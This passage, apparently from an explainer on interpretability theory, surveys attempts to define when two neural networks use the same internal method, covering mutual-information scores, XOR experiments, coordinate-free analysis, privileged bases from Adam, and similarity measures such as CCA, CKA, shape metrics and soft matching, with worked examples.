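To turn the argument into a proof, one has to compare how many settings produce each representation, which takes a rule for when two settings produce the same one. Teams could try to define that rule. They could also define "the representation of the data", or what it means for a network to use some of its parameters' freedom but not the rest. Wentworth set the same three requirements for all of these:

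- *Testability*: researchers can look for the thing directly in a trained network, with approximations if necessary. This keeps the definition grounded.
- *Generalizability*: the definition clearly extends to systems unlike current networks, perhaps even biological ones.
- *Provability*: the definition makes it possible to prove, up to approximations and with high probability, that training finds more compressed representations.

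A definition can do well on the other two requirements and still fail provability. For example, equality of outputs on the training data is testable and general, but it puts every perfect solution into one group, so nobody could use it to show that compressed solutions outnumber uncompressed ones. But none of the three requirements specifies a pair of networks that must count as the same or as different, so the teams had to find their own examples.

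### Solving a cube from white or from yellow

One team worked on the question of sameness, partly because it expected most of the others to work on basin volumes. It started with the Rubik's cube, which people solve using memorized sequences of turns that move certain pieces without disturbing the part already solved. Someone who solves the white face first and the yellow face last could instead start with yellow and finish with white, or could replace every clockwise quarter turn with three anticlockwise ones. Both changes are simple, and after either one it feels natural to say the method is the same.

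The team first proposed that two networks do the same thing internally if a simple function turns one into the other without changing the outputs. Reordering the neurons is a simple function, whereas training a new network on the old one's outputs is a very complex one, and the new network may work quite differently.

This proposal applies to cube solving, computer programs and networks. But testing it would require measuring how simple a function is and searching through all the functions that might connect two networks. Doubrovinski's distance between programs makes a similar idea precise, but no procedure can estimate that distance even roughly. The team hoped to avoid the search by using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, because an invertible translation loses no information. But mutual information applies to quantities that vary, so the team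 would have needed a population of networks. It estimated that it would need several billion networks trained on several trillion tasks.

Next, the team considered whether two procedures go through the same intermediate states. Three anticlockwise turns and one clockwise turn meet this criterion because they leave the cube in the same state. The white-first and yellow-first solutions don't meet it. Starting from the same scrambled cube, they share only the first and last states, and the team saw no simple function that translates between the others.

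We can translate a white-first solution into a yellow-first one by turning the scrambled cube upside down and renaming the colours to match, but the result solves a different scramble. Two networks can be related in the same way. The mirror image of D is 2ReLU(−x) − ReLU(10 − x) + 10, which computes |x| for every x up to 10. On the input 4, D's hidden activations are 4 and 14, while its mirror image has 0 and 6, which are D's activations on the input −4. Anyone who regards white-first and yellow-first solving as one method has reason to say the same about D and its mirror image. A definition that matches neurons by their activations on the same inputs would count these two networks as different, so the cube example suggests that it is too fine.

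### A score based on mutual information

The team nevertheless kept comparing states, and later said this was where it began to go wrong. It looked for a one-to-one correspondence between the states of two layers and used mutual information to measure how close the layers came to having such a correspondence.

The entropy H(x) of a layer's activations x is the average number of bits it takes to specify them. The mutual information of two layers is I(x, y) = H(x) + H(y) − H(x, y), where H(x, y) is the entropy of both layers together. The team divided this by the joint entropy to get a ratio,

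R(x, y) = I(x, y) / H(x, y),

which is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's and 0 when the two are independent. The similarity of a network with m layers and a network with n layers was the average of R over all mn pairs of layers.

This score can be tested on small tasks, and it can compare layers of any width and networks of any depth. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't affect it. But the team noticed that a network doesn't necessarily get its highest score when compared with itself, which is a basic defect.

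For example, suppose the inputs are five random bits, and network X has three layers, of which the first two preserve all five bits and the last keeps only one. A five-bit layer and a one-bit layer have 1 bit of mutual information and a joint entropy of 5 bits, so their ratio is 0.2. When we compare X with itself, five of the nine pairs have a ratio of 1 and the other four 0.2, for an average of 0.64. If network Y preserves all five bits in all three layers, six of the nine pairs between X and Y have a ratio of 1. The average is then 0.73, so X scores as more similar to Y than to itself.

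This happens because the average includes pairs such as X's first layer and its last. Scoring each layer only against its best match would fix this, because every network would then score 1 against itself. It wouldn't improve discrimination, though, because the ratio is 1 for any two layers that preserve all the information in the input, whatever form the information takes. A layer that only copies the input would match a layer that has done most of the network's computation, as long as the second layer also preserves all the information.

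The amount of information a layer is measured to hold also depends on how finely its activations are distinguished. *What's the Right Way to Think About Information Theoretic Quantities* points out that mutual information is infinite when one continuous quantity is a deterministic function of another, as a layer's activations are of the input. Sorting the values into bins makes it finite, but the choice of bins seems ad hoc. The team's tasks had only 32 possible inputs, so no layer could hold more than 5 bits, but the team still had to decide when two activations were equal, and chose a threshold of 0.00001 for the average difference per unit. If a layer responds strongly to one bit and changes by only 0.0001 in response to the other four, it holds 5 bits under this threshold and 1 bit under a threshold of 0.001.

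To test the score, the team trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and 20 others to return a random but fixed bit for each sequence. The team reasoned that a network can pick out the first bit in many ways but can do little with a random table except memorize it. They therefore expected the table networks to have more information in common with one another than the first-bit networks do.

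The results were messy. The final layers of the table networks had slightly more information in common at the low end, and perhaps a few bits more on average. The team took this as evidence against its theory, and even more as evidence that the experiment was poorly designed. A clear difference wouldn't have meant much either, because the tasks alone could produce the predicted pattern. A first-bit network can discard four of the five bits immediately, but a table network usually needs all five until it has found the answer. The team also had no pair of networks known to share a method, so it couldn't check whether the score was right. It never connected the score to the size of basins, so the work didn't get as far as provability.

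The team's last idea was better in this respect. The plan was to build networks by hand so that each neuron computed a known logical function, find the inputs that activated those neurons most, and see which neurons in a trained network responded to the same inputs. The team had trained only two networks for this when time ran out.

### Two experiments with XOR

Other work from the programme used a smaller task, XOR (exclusive or), in which a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The data set has four points.

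*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, by another team at the sprint, measured the breadth of basins using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along different directions in parameter space, and a near-zero eigenvalue indicates a flat direction. In the two-parameter example above, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The team counted the near-zero eigenvalues after each of 150 training runs, for networks of several widths. They expected most runs to end in the basins with the most flat directions, but the most common count was slightly below the maximum, and fewer runs reached the maximum as the networks got wider. They suggested, among other explanations, that slightly narrower basins have more symmetric copies.

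The count is testable, and it bears directly on the argument about compression. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, also from SERI MATS, proposes a mechanism that would connect the count to compression. When a network discards information that distinguishes two training inputs, the gradients of its outputs on those inputs tend to become linearly dependent, which leaves more directions flat. But counting flat directions doesn't show whether the method stays the same along them, since the shape and colour networks share a basin and still use different methods. A commenter on the team's post therefore suggested separately counting the directions that lead to equally good but functionally different models.

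Paths between solutions have the same weakness. In *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) looked for continuous paths of optimal models between any two optimal models. Charlie Steiner objected that a network's unused neurons could turn into an entirely different model, which could then gradually replace the original along such a path.

In the other XOR experiment, a SERI MATS fellow mentored by Wentworth examined how the trained networks computed XOR. The fellow trained a network with two hidden sigmoid units 100 times and plotted the learned parameters with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane. The runs formed clusters with accuracies of 50%, 75% and 100%. Every network in the 100% cluster had the same internal structure of approximate NAND, NOR and implication gates. (XOR is true exactly when NAND is true and NOR is false, so strictly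 speaking the output unit computes the negation of an implication.) The networks in the 75% cluster all used three NOR gates.

This is some evidence that networks with nearby parameters tend to use the same method. However, swapping the two hidden units does not change the function, so about half of the perfect networks should have had NAND and NOR in the opposite order. The fellow found no cluster of networks with that order and suspected that the sample was too small. If both orders were equally likely, the chance that ten perfect runs would all have the same order is 1 in 512, so either very few runs succeeded or something in the set-up favoured one order.

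The fellow also trained 20 networks with a third hidden unit. About 70% of them could lose a unit and still compute XOR. In at least one of the others, two hidden units computed the same logical function and each supplied half of the output. Removing one broke the network, and doubling the other's outgoing weight repaired it. So the split neuron from the opening example does occur in trained networks, which strengthens the case against definitions that require a one-to-one match between neurons.

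### Invariance to every change of coordinates

The sprint teams had to decide which differences between internal states to ignore. Some interpretability researchers assign meaning to single neurons and others to directions in activation space. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, Wentworth suspects that neither choice is right. He therefore explores the most permissive answer by investigating what structure remains if a method's findings must not depend on any choice of coordinates.

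Suppose f computes a layer's activations x from the layer before, and h computes the next layer from x. For any reversible function g, we can describe the layer by g(x) instead of x. If we apply g after f and g⁻¹ before h, the two cancel and the network's output stays the same. The function g can be a reordering, a rescaling, a rotation or a non-linear change, such as a switch to polar coordinates. Coordinate freedom is the requirement that an interpretability method find the same structure before and after every such change. Wentworth assumes that the functions are differentiable.

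Near a given point, the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes how small changes in one layer's activations affect the next layer's. Its rank is the number of independent directions of change that get through. Changing the coordinates of the two layers multiplies the Jacobian on the left and right by invertible matrices. Such multiplications can turn any matrix into any other of the same shape and rank, so the rank is the only feature of the Jacobian that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

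The Jacobian's rank is still useful. In Wentworth's example, a layer computes 512 numbers from 512 others but depends on them only through a 22-number summary, so its Jacobian has rank at most 22 everywhere, in any coordinates. He suggests computing the Jacobian at many points and checking whether its rank is consistently low, at least approximately.

However, approximate rank isn't coordinate-free. A Jacobian with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an approximate rank of 1. If we measure the second output in units a thousand times smaller, both diagonal entries become 1, and the approximate rank becomes 2. A testable definition needs some tolerance, because a trained network may depend only approximately on a small summary, but no such tolerance has a fixed meaning if we can change coordinates freely.

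**Globally, only topology is preserved.** Wentworth first considers functions that send each of the numbers 1 to 5 to one of those numbers. One function might send 1, 2 and 3 to one value and 4 and 5 to another, while a second might send 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one value and 5 to another. Both compress five inputs into two outputs, but no relabelling of inputs and outputs turns the first into the second, because relabelling can't change the sizes of the level sets (groups of inputs with the same output). These sizes are 3 and 2 for the first function and 4 and 1 for the second.

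Coordinate freedom preserves only the sizes of a function's level sets. If two functions have level sets of the same sizes, we can match up the level sets and then their outputs. There are 3,125 functions from five values to five values, but only seven ways to divide five inputs into groups by size, so coordinate freedom leaves seven kinds of function.

With continuous activations, a smooth reversible function can change even the sizes, because it can stretch a short interval over the whole number line. It still preserves the topology of the level sets. For x² + y², the inputs with a given positive output form a circle, while for the function x they form a straight line. Both functions have rank 1 away from the origin, but no smooth change of coordinates turns a circle into a line.

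This argument considers each layer's function separately. Two consecutive functions have to use the same coordinates for the layer between them, so changes of coordinates preserve a little more. For example, if the first function only outputs 1 and 2, they preserve whether the second function sends those two values to the same output or to different ones. Across several layers, they also preserve the rank of each product of consecutive Jacobians.

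### Why sparsity carries no information

Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability and that topology would add a small amount. The most important thing missing was sparsity, meaning that each part of a layer depends on only a few parts of the previous layer. Sparse connections make a network easier to divide into understandable pieces. But if every change of coordinates is allowed, we can always find coordinates in which a layer is sparse, so we learn nothing about the network by finding them.

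Suppose a layer computes 2a + b and a + b from the inputs a and b, so each output depends on both inputs. We can instead describe the outputs by their difference, which is a, and by twice the second output minus the first, which is b. Each of these new coordinates depends on only one input. Similarly, if we describe the output of any reversible layer by the input that produced it, the layer appears to do nothing.

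Coordinate freedom is therefore far too coarse as a definition of sameness. If we may also relabel the outputs, a network that encrypts its input with a fixed key counts as the same as one that copies its input. Definitions based on interventions have a similar problem when they don't restrict the alignment map.

Wentworth concluded that something has to restrict the allowed changes of coordinates, and he considered three possible sources. One is the data, since neighbouring pixels in an image are related and an arbitrary change of coordinates would destroy that relationship. He was reluctant to rely on this because he wanted to use only what the network had learned, not what people already know about images. A commenter replied that people build such knowledge into networks anyway, for example in convolutional layers, which process an image in small windows.

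The option Wentworth found most promising starts from the random distribution of the initial parameters. The coordinates that make a layer sparse may be very sensitive to its parameters. If a layer computes a + b and a + 1.001b, the coordinates that recover a and b involve factors of about 1,000. If 1.001 becomes 0.999, the layer hardly changes, but those factors reverse their signs. Wentworth suggested allowing only changes of coordinates that aren't so sensitive. Sparsity would then be informative again, since not every layer would have a suitable set of coordinates.

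He also considered SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the standard training method that repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. He thought that if training favours certain coordinates, one should study the whole training process in a coordinate-free way. He guessed that this would mostly lead back to parameter sensitivity.

### Privileged bases

Several of the replies concerned privileged bases. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a layer has a privileged basis when part of the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the directions of individual neurons special. Features are then more likely to line up with the neurons, but they don't have to. One commenter argued that privileged bases usually come from activation functions such as ReLU, because the first linear layer mixes the data's original coordinates and the usual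 random initialization favours no direction.

Wentworth answered that ReLU is no longer enough once non-linear changes of coordinates are allowed. A rotation would disrupt the way ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but under coordinate freedom the transformed layer doesn't have to contain ReLUs.

Another commenter proposed dealing with this by allowing only changes after which every layer can still be written, at least approximately, as a neural network layer. For exact changes in ReLU networks, this leaves only reordering and rescaling, apart from the hidden symmetries that some networks have. This restriction is probably the most useful of those proposed for defining sameness, because it excludes the encryption example and makes sparsity informative again.

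Experiments support the idea that activation functions create privileged bases. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual activation functions with ones that single out other directions, and found that trained networks' activations clustered only around the new directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the basis matters, but networks don't need one particular basis to reach the same accuracy.

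No activation function acts on the separate coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, so in theory its basis shouldn't be special. A large feature should spread over many coordinates, with each one holding roughly 1/√d of the feature's size in a stream of d dimensions. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for values with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

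Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the coordinate-dependent parts of the normalization made no real difference. Rotating the finished model's residual stream, with matching changes to its weights, barely affected the loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well. That left Adam, a popular variant of SGD, as the most likely cause.

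Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If the first gradient is (10, 0.1), SGD moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves equally far along both. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, SGD still takes the same step, but Adam moves only along the original first axis. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model with each method. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a small model.

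*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a simpler problem, where the network has to fit a matrix. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's solution the same up to rounding error. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs affected neither. Wentworth's idea that training might supply preferred coordinates therefore fits Adam but not plain gradient descent.

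A definition of sameness should treat a privileged basis that comes from Adam differently from one that comes from ReLU. Rotating a hidden ReLU layer generally changes the network's function, but a suitable transformer does the same computation after its residual stream is rotated, if its weights are adjusted to match. A definition should count the rotated transformer as the same network, even though its coordinates no longer look special.

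The original coordinates can still help researchers find what two models have in common. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher in the original coordinates for all 12 pairs of models. In a separate comparison of models that differed only in random seed and data order, the difference grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end.

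They also used linear regression to predict linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the activations. In every model, the regression relied on fewer coordinates in the original basis than after random rotations. Sparsity is informative here because the comparison allows only rotations, and most rotations would spread the same information over many coordinates. But the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find matched other models and linguistic features much better than the original coordinates did. Matching single coordinates would therefore miss most of what these models have in common.

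## Rotation and uniform scaling, but not every linear map

Coordinate freedom allows so many changes to a layer's activations that almost nothing remains to compare. Researchers who measure representational similarity have mostly debated smaller groups of changes, nearly all of them linear. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that a measure should be invariant to orthogonal transformation and isotropic scaling, but not to every invertible linear transformation. Several later papers use these criteria as a checklist for new measures.

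Let X be the matrix of a layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of p neurons. An orthogonal transformation replaces X with XQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Isotropic scaling multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number. An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XA for any invertible matrix A, so it can stretch some directions more than others.

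### The theorem about wide layers

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring all invertible linear maps. The next layer's weights can undo any such map, so everything downstream stays the same.

Suppose a measure s(X, Z), which compares representations X and Z, never changes when X is replaced with XA, for any invertible matrix A. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if X and Y are both n × p matrices of rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. Rank n means that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. This requires at least as many neurons in the layer as inputs, and it is usual in layers that wide.

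The proof constructs a linear map from X to Y:

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent. Add p − n further rows that form a basis for the directions at right angles to them. The result is an invertible square matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible too.
3. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
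4. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

For example, on the inputs −1 and 1, network A's hidden activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose some other layer gives (5, 2) and (1, 3). The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (5, 2) turns A's activations into the other layer's. The same trick works for any pair of activations that aren't multiples of each other, so a layer with random weights would score exactly as well as a trained one. (Many measures first subtract each column's mean. This lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, and the argument still works with that number.)

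One solution is to use more inputs than the layer has neurons. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, and that it would be odd for a measure to need more data than training did. This is less of a problem for language models, because a modest amount of text contains more tokens than a layer has neurons.

Their other objections concern scale and apply at any width. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions changes what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Distances between activations depend mainly on these components, and these distances are useful, for example in transferring the style of one picture to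 another. A measure that ignores every linear map gives a pair of networks that match only in their large components the same score as a pair that match only in their small ones.

This is good evidence that scale carries information about training and the data. It is weaker evidence about how a network computes its outputs, because the next layer of a trained network can still cancel any stretching. The argument is therefore stronger when the question is whether training produced similar representations than when it is whether two networks compute their outputs by the same steps.

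### The reasons for allowing rotations

Orthogonal transformations include every reordering of the neurons, so a measure that ignores them automatically meets that requirement. They also preserve the lengths of activation vectors and the distances between them, and the theorem about wide layers doesn't apply to them. Kornblith and colleagues add an argument from training. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian values, then inserting a fixed rotation into the network doesn't change the distribution of training paths. (This holds for gradient descent but not for Adam.)

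They offer less of an argument for isotropic scaling and just expect a measure to be unaffected by it, but they do explain why they stop at isotropic scaling. The singular value decomposition expresses any invertible matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a separate positive stretch along each axis, then another rotation or reflection. A measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons is therefore unaffected by *every* invertible linear map, so the theorem applies to it.

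Rescaling single neurons is harmless in a hidden ReLU layer, but no measure can ignore both that and rotation and still distinguish between wide layers. Kornblith chooses a measure that ignores rotation rather than single-neuron rescaling. This seems the wrong choice for hidden ReLU layers, since a rotation generally doesn't commute with the activation function. It fits much better for a transformer's value vectors, or for its residual stream if the normalization permits, because rotation is a real symmetry there.

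Isotropic scaling, which multiplies every feature by the same factor, is easy to confuse with rescaling features individually. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, adopt Kornblith's three conditions but make this mistake when they explain isotropic scaling.

### Centred kernel alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fails the requirement not to ignore every linear map. CCA finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear map changes the weights in these sums but not which sums are available, so the average stays the same. SVCCA, a variant that first discards directions with little variance, has the same invariance as long as it keeps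 the same directions.

If we use linear regression to predict X from Y and measure the share of X's variance explained, applying any invertible linear map to Y doesn't change the result, so the measure fails this requirement for Y. When Y has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, the fit is usually perfect whatever X is.

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommend is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For matrices X and Y whose columns have mean zero, the linear version is

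CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA is also the cosine between the n × n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each written as one long list. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations, so it records which inputs the layer represents as alike. Both networks received the same inputs, so each entry corresponds to the same pair in both lists, even if the layers have different widths. Rotating the activations has no effect, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Scaling them all by the same factor has no effect either, because the factor cancels in the fraction.

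CKA is also closely related to CCA. Both add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of X and those of Y, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of the two components, so low-variance components barely count. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers trained on a ten-class task shared about ten directions in the last layer before the output.

### CKA on the absolute-value networks

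We can compute CKA by hand for the small networks in the opening example. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the activations of A's units are (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting each unit's mean, 0.75, gives the columns (−0.75, −0.75, 0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75). C has the same columns with the first one doubled. D's first column is the same as A's, and its second is x + 10, which becomes (−2, −1, 1, 2) after centring.

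| Matrix of dot products | Entries | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 2.75, −2.25, −2.25, 2.75 | 25.25 |
| C with C | 11, −4.5, −4.5, 2.75 | 169.0625 |
| D with D | 2.75, 5, 5, 10 | 157.5625 |
| C with A | 5.5, −4.5, −2.25, 2.75 | 63.125 |
| D with A | 2.75, −2.25, 5, −5 | 62.625 |

For A and C, CKA is 63.125 / √(25.25 × 169.0625) = 63.125 / 65.336, or about 0.966. For A and D, it is 62.625 / √(25.25 × 157.5625) = 62.625 / 63.075, or about 0.993.

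CKA therefore rates D as more similar to A than C is, even though C is A with one neuron rescaled, while D computes its output differently and fails for inputs below −10. This is because about 91% of the variance in A's activations lies along one direction, the difference between its two units, which is x. One of D's units is x plus a constant, so D's largest component is close to A's. Doubling C's first unit tilts C's largest component towards the positive inputs.

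In wider layers the effect can be much larger. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. If we multiply one neuron's activations by a very large factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, the CKA between the old layer and the new one approaches 1/√100 = 0.1, even though the network still computes the same function. CKA's invariance to uniform scaling doesn't prevent this drop, because uniform scaling multiplies all 100 neurons by the same factor.

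### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed an experimental check. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The networks had the same ten-layer design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing at random among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

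| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result did a lot to establish CKA, but it depends on the kind of network. The same team ran the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using activations for 75,804 tokens. Every measure did much better than chance. The team took activations at four places within each layer, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of them, with the largest gap being 95.2% to 73.6%.

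At one of those places, the transformer multiplies each channel by a separate learned number. CCA's score stayed at 87.8% after this step, because such rescaling doesn't affect CCA, while linear CKA's score rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. Kornblith and colleagues see it as an advantage of CKA that it detects structure CCA misses. But the next layer's weights could absorb the learned numbers without changing the function, so the rescaling that raised CKA's score needn't be part of what the network computes.

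A measure can also do well on this test while ignoring nearly all the detail in a layer's representation. Chen and colleagues built one that links each image to the few images a layer represents as most similar to it, then compares these links across layers. It matched layers better than CKA did. Reducing the links from ten per image to one lowered its accuracy by less than six percentage points. With only five images, it found the right layer about 61% of the time in one architecture and 84% in another. The test also doesn't show whether two matching layers use the same method, since nobody knows whether the ten networks do. Later tests with known answers revealed more of CKA's weaknesses.

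### The triangle inequality

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* requires the distance between representations to be a metric. This means that it is zero exactly when the representations are equivalent, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The triangle inequality acts as a weak form of transitivity. If X and Y are each within 0.1 of Z, they are within 0.2 of each other. Without the inequality, X and Y can both be close to Z and still be far from each other, which undermines methods that cluster networks. Even with it, a threshold on the distance doesn't give an equivalence relation.

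Turning a similarity score into a distance by subtracting it from 1 can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the similarity is a cosine, and Z lies halfway between X and Y, at 30 degrees from each. The distances from X to Z and from Z to Y are each 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, but the distance from X to Y is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, which is more than their sum. Using the angle as the distance fixes this, since 30 + 30 = 60. Taking the arccosine also works for the average correlation in CCA, and for CKA because CKA is a cosine.

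Such violations occur with real data. The shape-metrics paper compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using one minus a regularized average correlation, and 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions violated the triangle inequality for at least one choice of third region. About 10% of pairs of artificial networks, compared by their first layer, also violated it. Switching to the angle changed how a clustering method grouped the brain regions.

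The paper gives a general recipe for metrics. Choose a group of transformations that preserve distances, and define d(X, Y) as the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all T in the group. To see why the triangle inequality holds, let S be the best alignment of Z to X and T the best alignment of Y to Z. Applying T and then S also aligns Y to X, though perhaps not in the best way, so

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YTS‖ ≤ ‖X − ZS‖ + ‖ZS − YTS‖.

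The last term equals ‖Z − YT‖ because S preserves distances, and the right-hand side is therefore d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

This recipe works for both rotations and reorderings, so requiring a metric doesn't favor either one. It doesn't directly work for rescaling single neurons or for general linear maps, because neither preserves distances. For linear maps, one can first transform each representation so that its activations vary equally in all directions, and then find the best rotation. The paper includes a setting that moves gradually from ignoring only rotations to ignoring every linear map. In its tests, metrics that ignored more needed more inputs before their values stabilized.

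Convolutional layers need a different group of transformations. They have a grid of positions for each channel, and a measure that treats every position in every channel as a separate neuron is unchanged by any scrambling of the image. The paper instead allows rotations that mix channels but not positions.

### Matching single neurons

The strictest choice is to ignore only the order of the neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023) defend this choice in *Soft Matching Distance* by pointing out that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes aren't all equivalent even though the next layer can undo a linear map. If single neurons respond to similar things in different networks, a measure that ignores rotation can't detect that similarity. In the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, many neurons respond to edges, but after a random rotation hardly any do. CKA and CCA still give the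 two versions a perfect similarity score.

For layers of equal width, one can use the recipe above with reorderings only. Khosla and Williams extend it to unequal widths. Each of X's Nₓ neurons gets a weight of 1/Nₓ and each of Y's N_y neurons gets 1/N_y. The method then finds the cheapest way to move the weight from X's neurons to Y's, where the cost of moving a unit of weight from neuron i to neuron j is the squared distance between their activations:

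d(X, Y)² = min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

Here Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved, each row of P adds up to 1/Nₓ, and each column adds up to 1/N_y. One neuron can therefore be partially matched to several others. This optimal transport distance is called the Wasserstein distance, and it satisfies the triangle inequality.

A simpler method is to match each neuron in X to its most similar neuron in Y and average the correlations. Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with a case where X has three neurons, Y has three entirely different ones, and Z has all six. X and Y each score 1 against Z but 0 against each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.5 against Z, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart.

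To test whether individual neurons recur across networks, they compared trained image classifiers after rotating one network's activations by increasing amounts. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, including when the two networks had different architectures or training data. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference on average. This is fairly good evidence that neurons recur across image classifiers, though they match only partly. In the language models that de Varda and colleagues compared, the original coordinates of the residual stream had a much smaller advantage.

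Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with human brain scans. Linear regression gave similar rankings whichever visual pathway they tried to predict. Soft matching distinguished the pathways and favoured the one that researchers associate with object recognition, as expected for networks trained on that task. This shows that a stricter measure can discriminate better, but it is weaker evidence about single neurons, because each point in a brain scan averages over a great many of them.

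### Comparing the order of distances

Another option is to keep Kornblith's invariances but use only the order of distances, not their sizes. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose two such measures. The triplet similarity index compares the distance from input a to b with the distance from a to c, and is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both layers. The quadruplet similarity index is the same share for quadruplets, comparing the distance from a to b with the distance from c to d. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve the order of distances, so they don't change either index. One minus either index satisfies the triangle inequality.

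These scores are easier to interpret than CKA. A triplet index of 0.8 means the layers agree on 80% of triplets, and unrelated representations score about 0.5 on average if ties are rare, regardless of layer width or the number of inputs. Outliers also have limited influence. Corrupting the activations for 10 of 1,000 inputs can change the triplet index by at most about 0.03, because only about 3% of triplets contain one of those inputs.

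The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and under suitable conditions the order of distances alone eventually determines a representation up to rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling. Using ordinal measures therefore doesn't change which transformations are ignored. *Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) also keeps Kornblith's three conditions and compares distances after bringing both representations to a common scale.

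### Different verdicts on the same networks

On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the measures give these results. All of them count A and B as identical.

| Measure | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Angle after the best rotation (smaller is more similar) | 10.5° | 10.9° |
| Soft matching, average correlation | 1 | 0.07 |
| Triplet similarity | 1 | 1 |
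| Quadruplet similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 |

CKA and the angle after the best rotation have the same invariances, but one places C closer to A and the other places D closer. Deciding what a measure should ignore therefore doesn't settle how it should rank the differences that remain.

The triplet index can't distinguish the three networks here because they all place the four inputs in the same order along a bent line. Adding the input −3 would separate A from C and D. In A, the activations for −1 are closer to those for 1 than to those for −3, while in C and D they are closer to those for −3. The quadruplet scores are low because of ties: the activations for −2 and −1 are exactly as far apart as those for 1 and 2 in A, but these distances differ in C and D.

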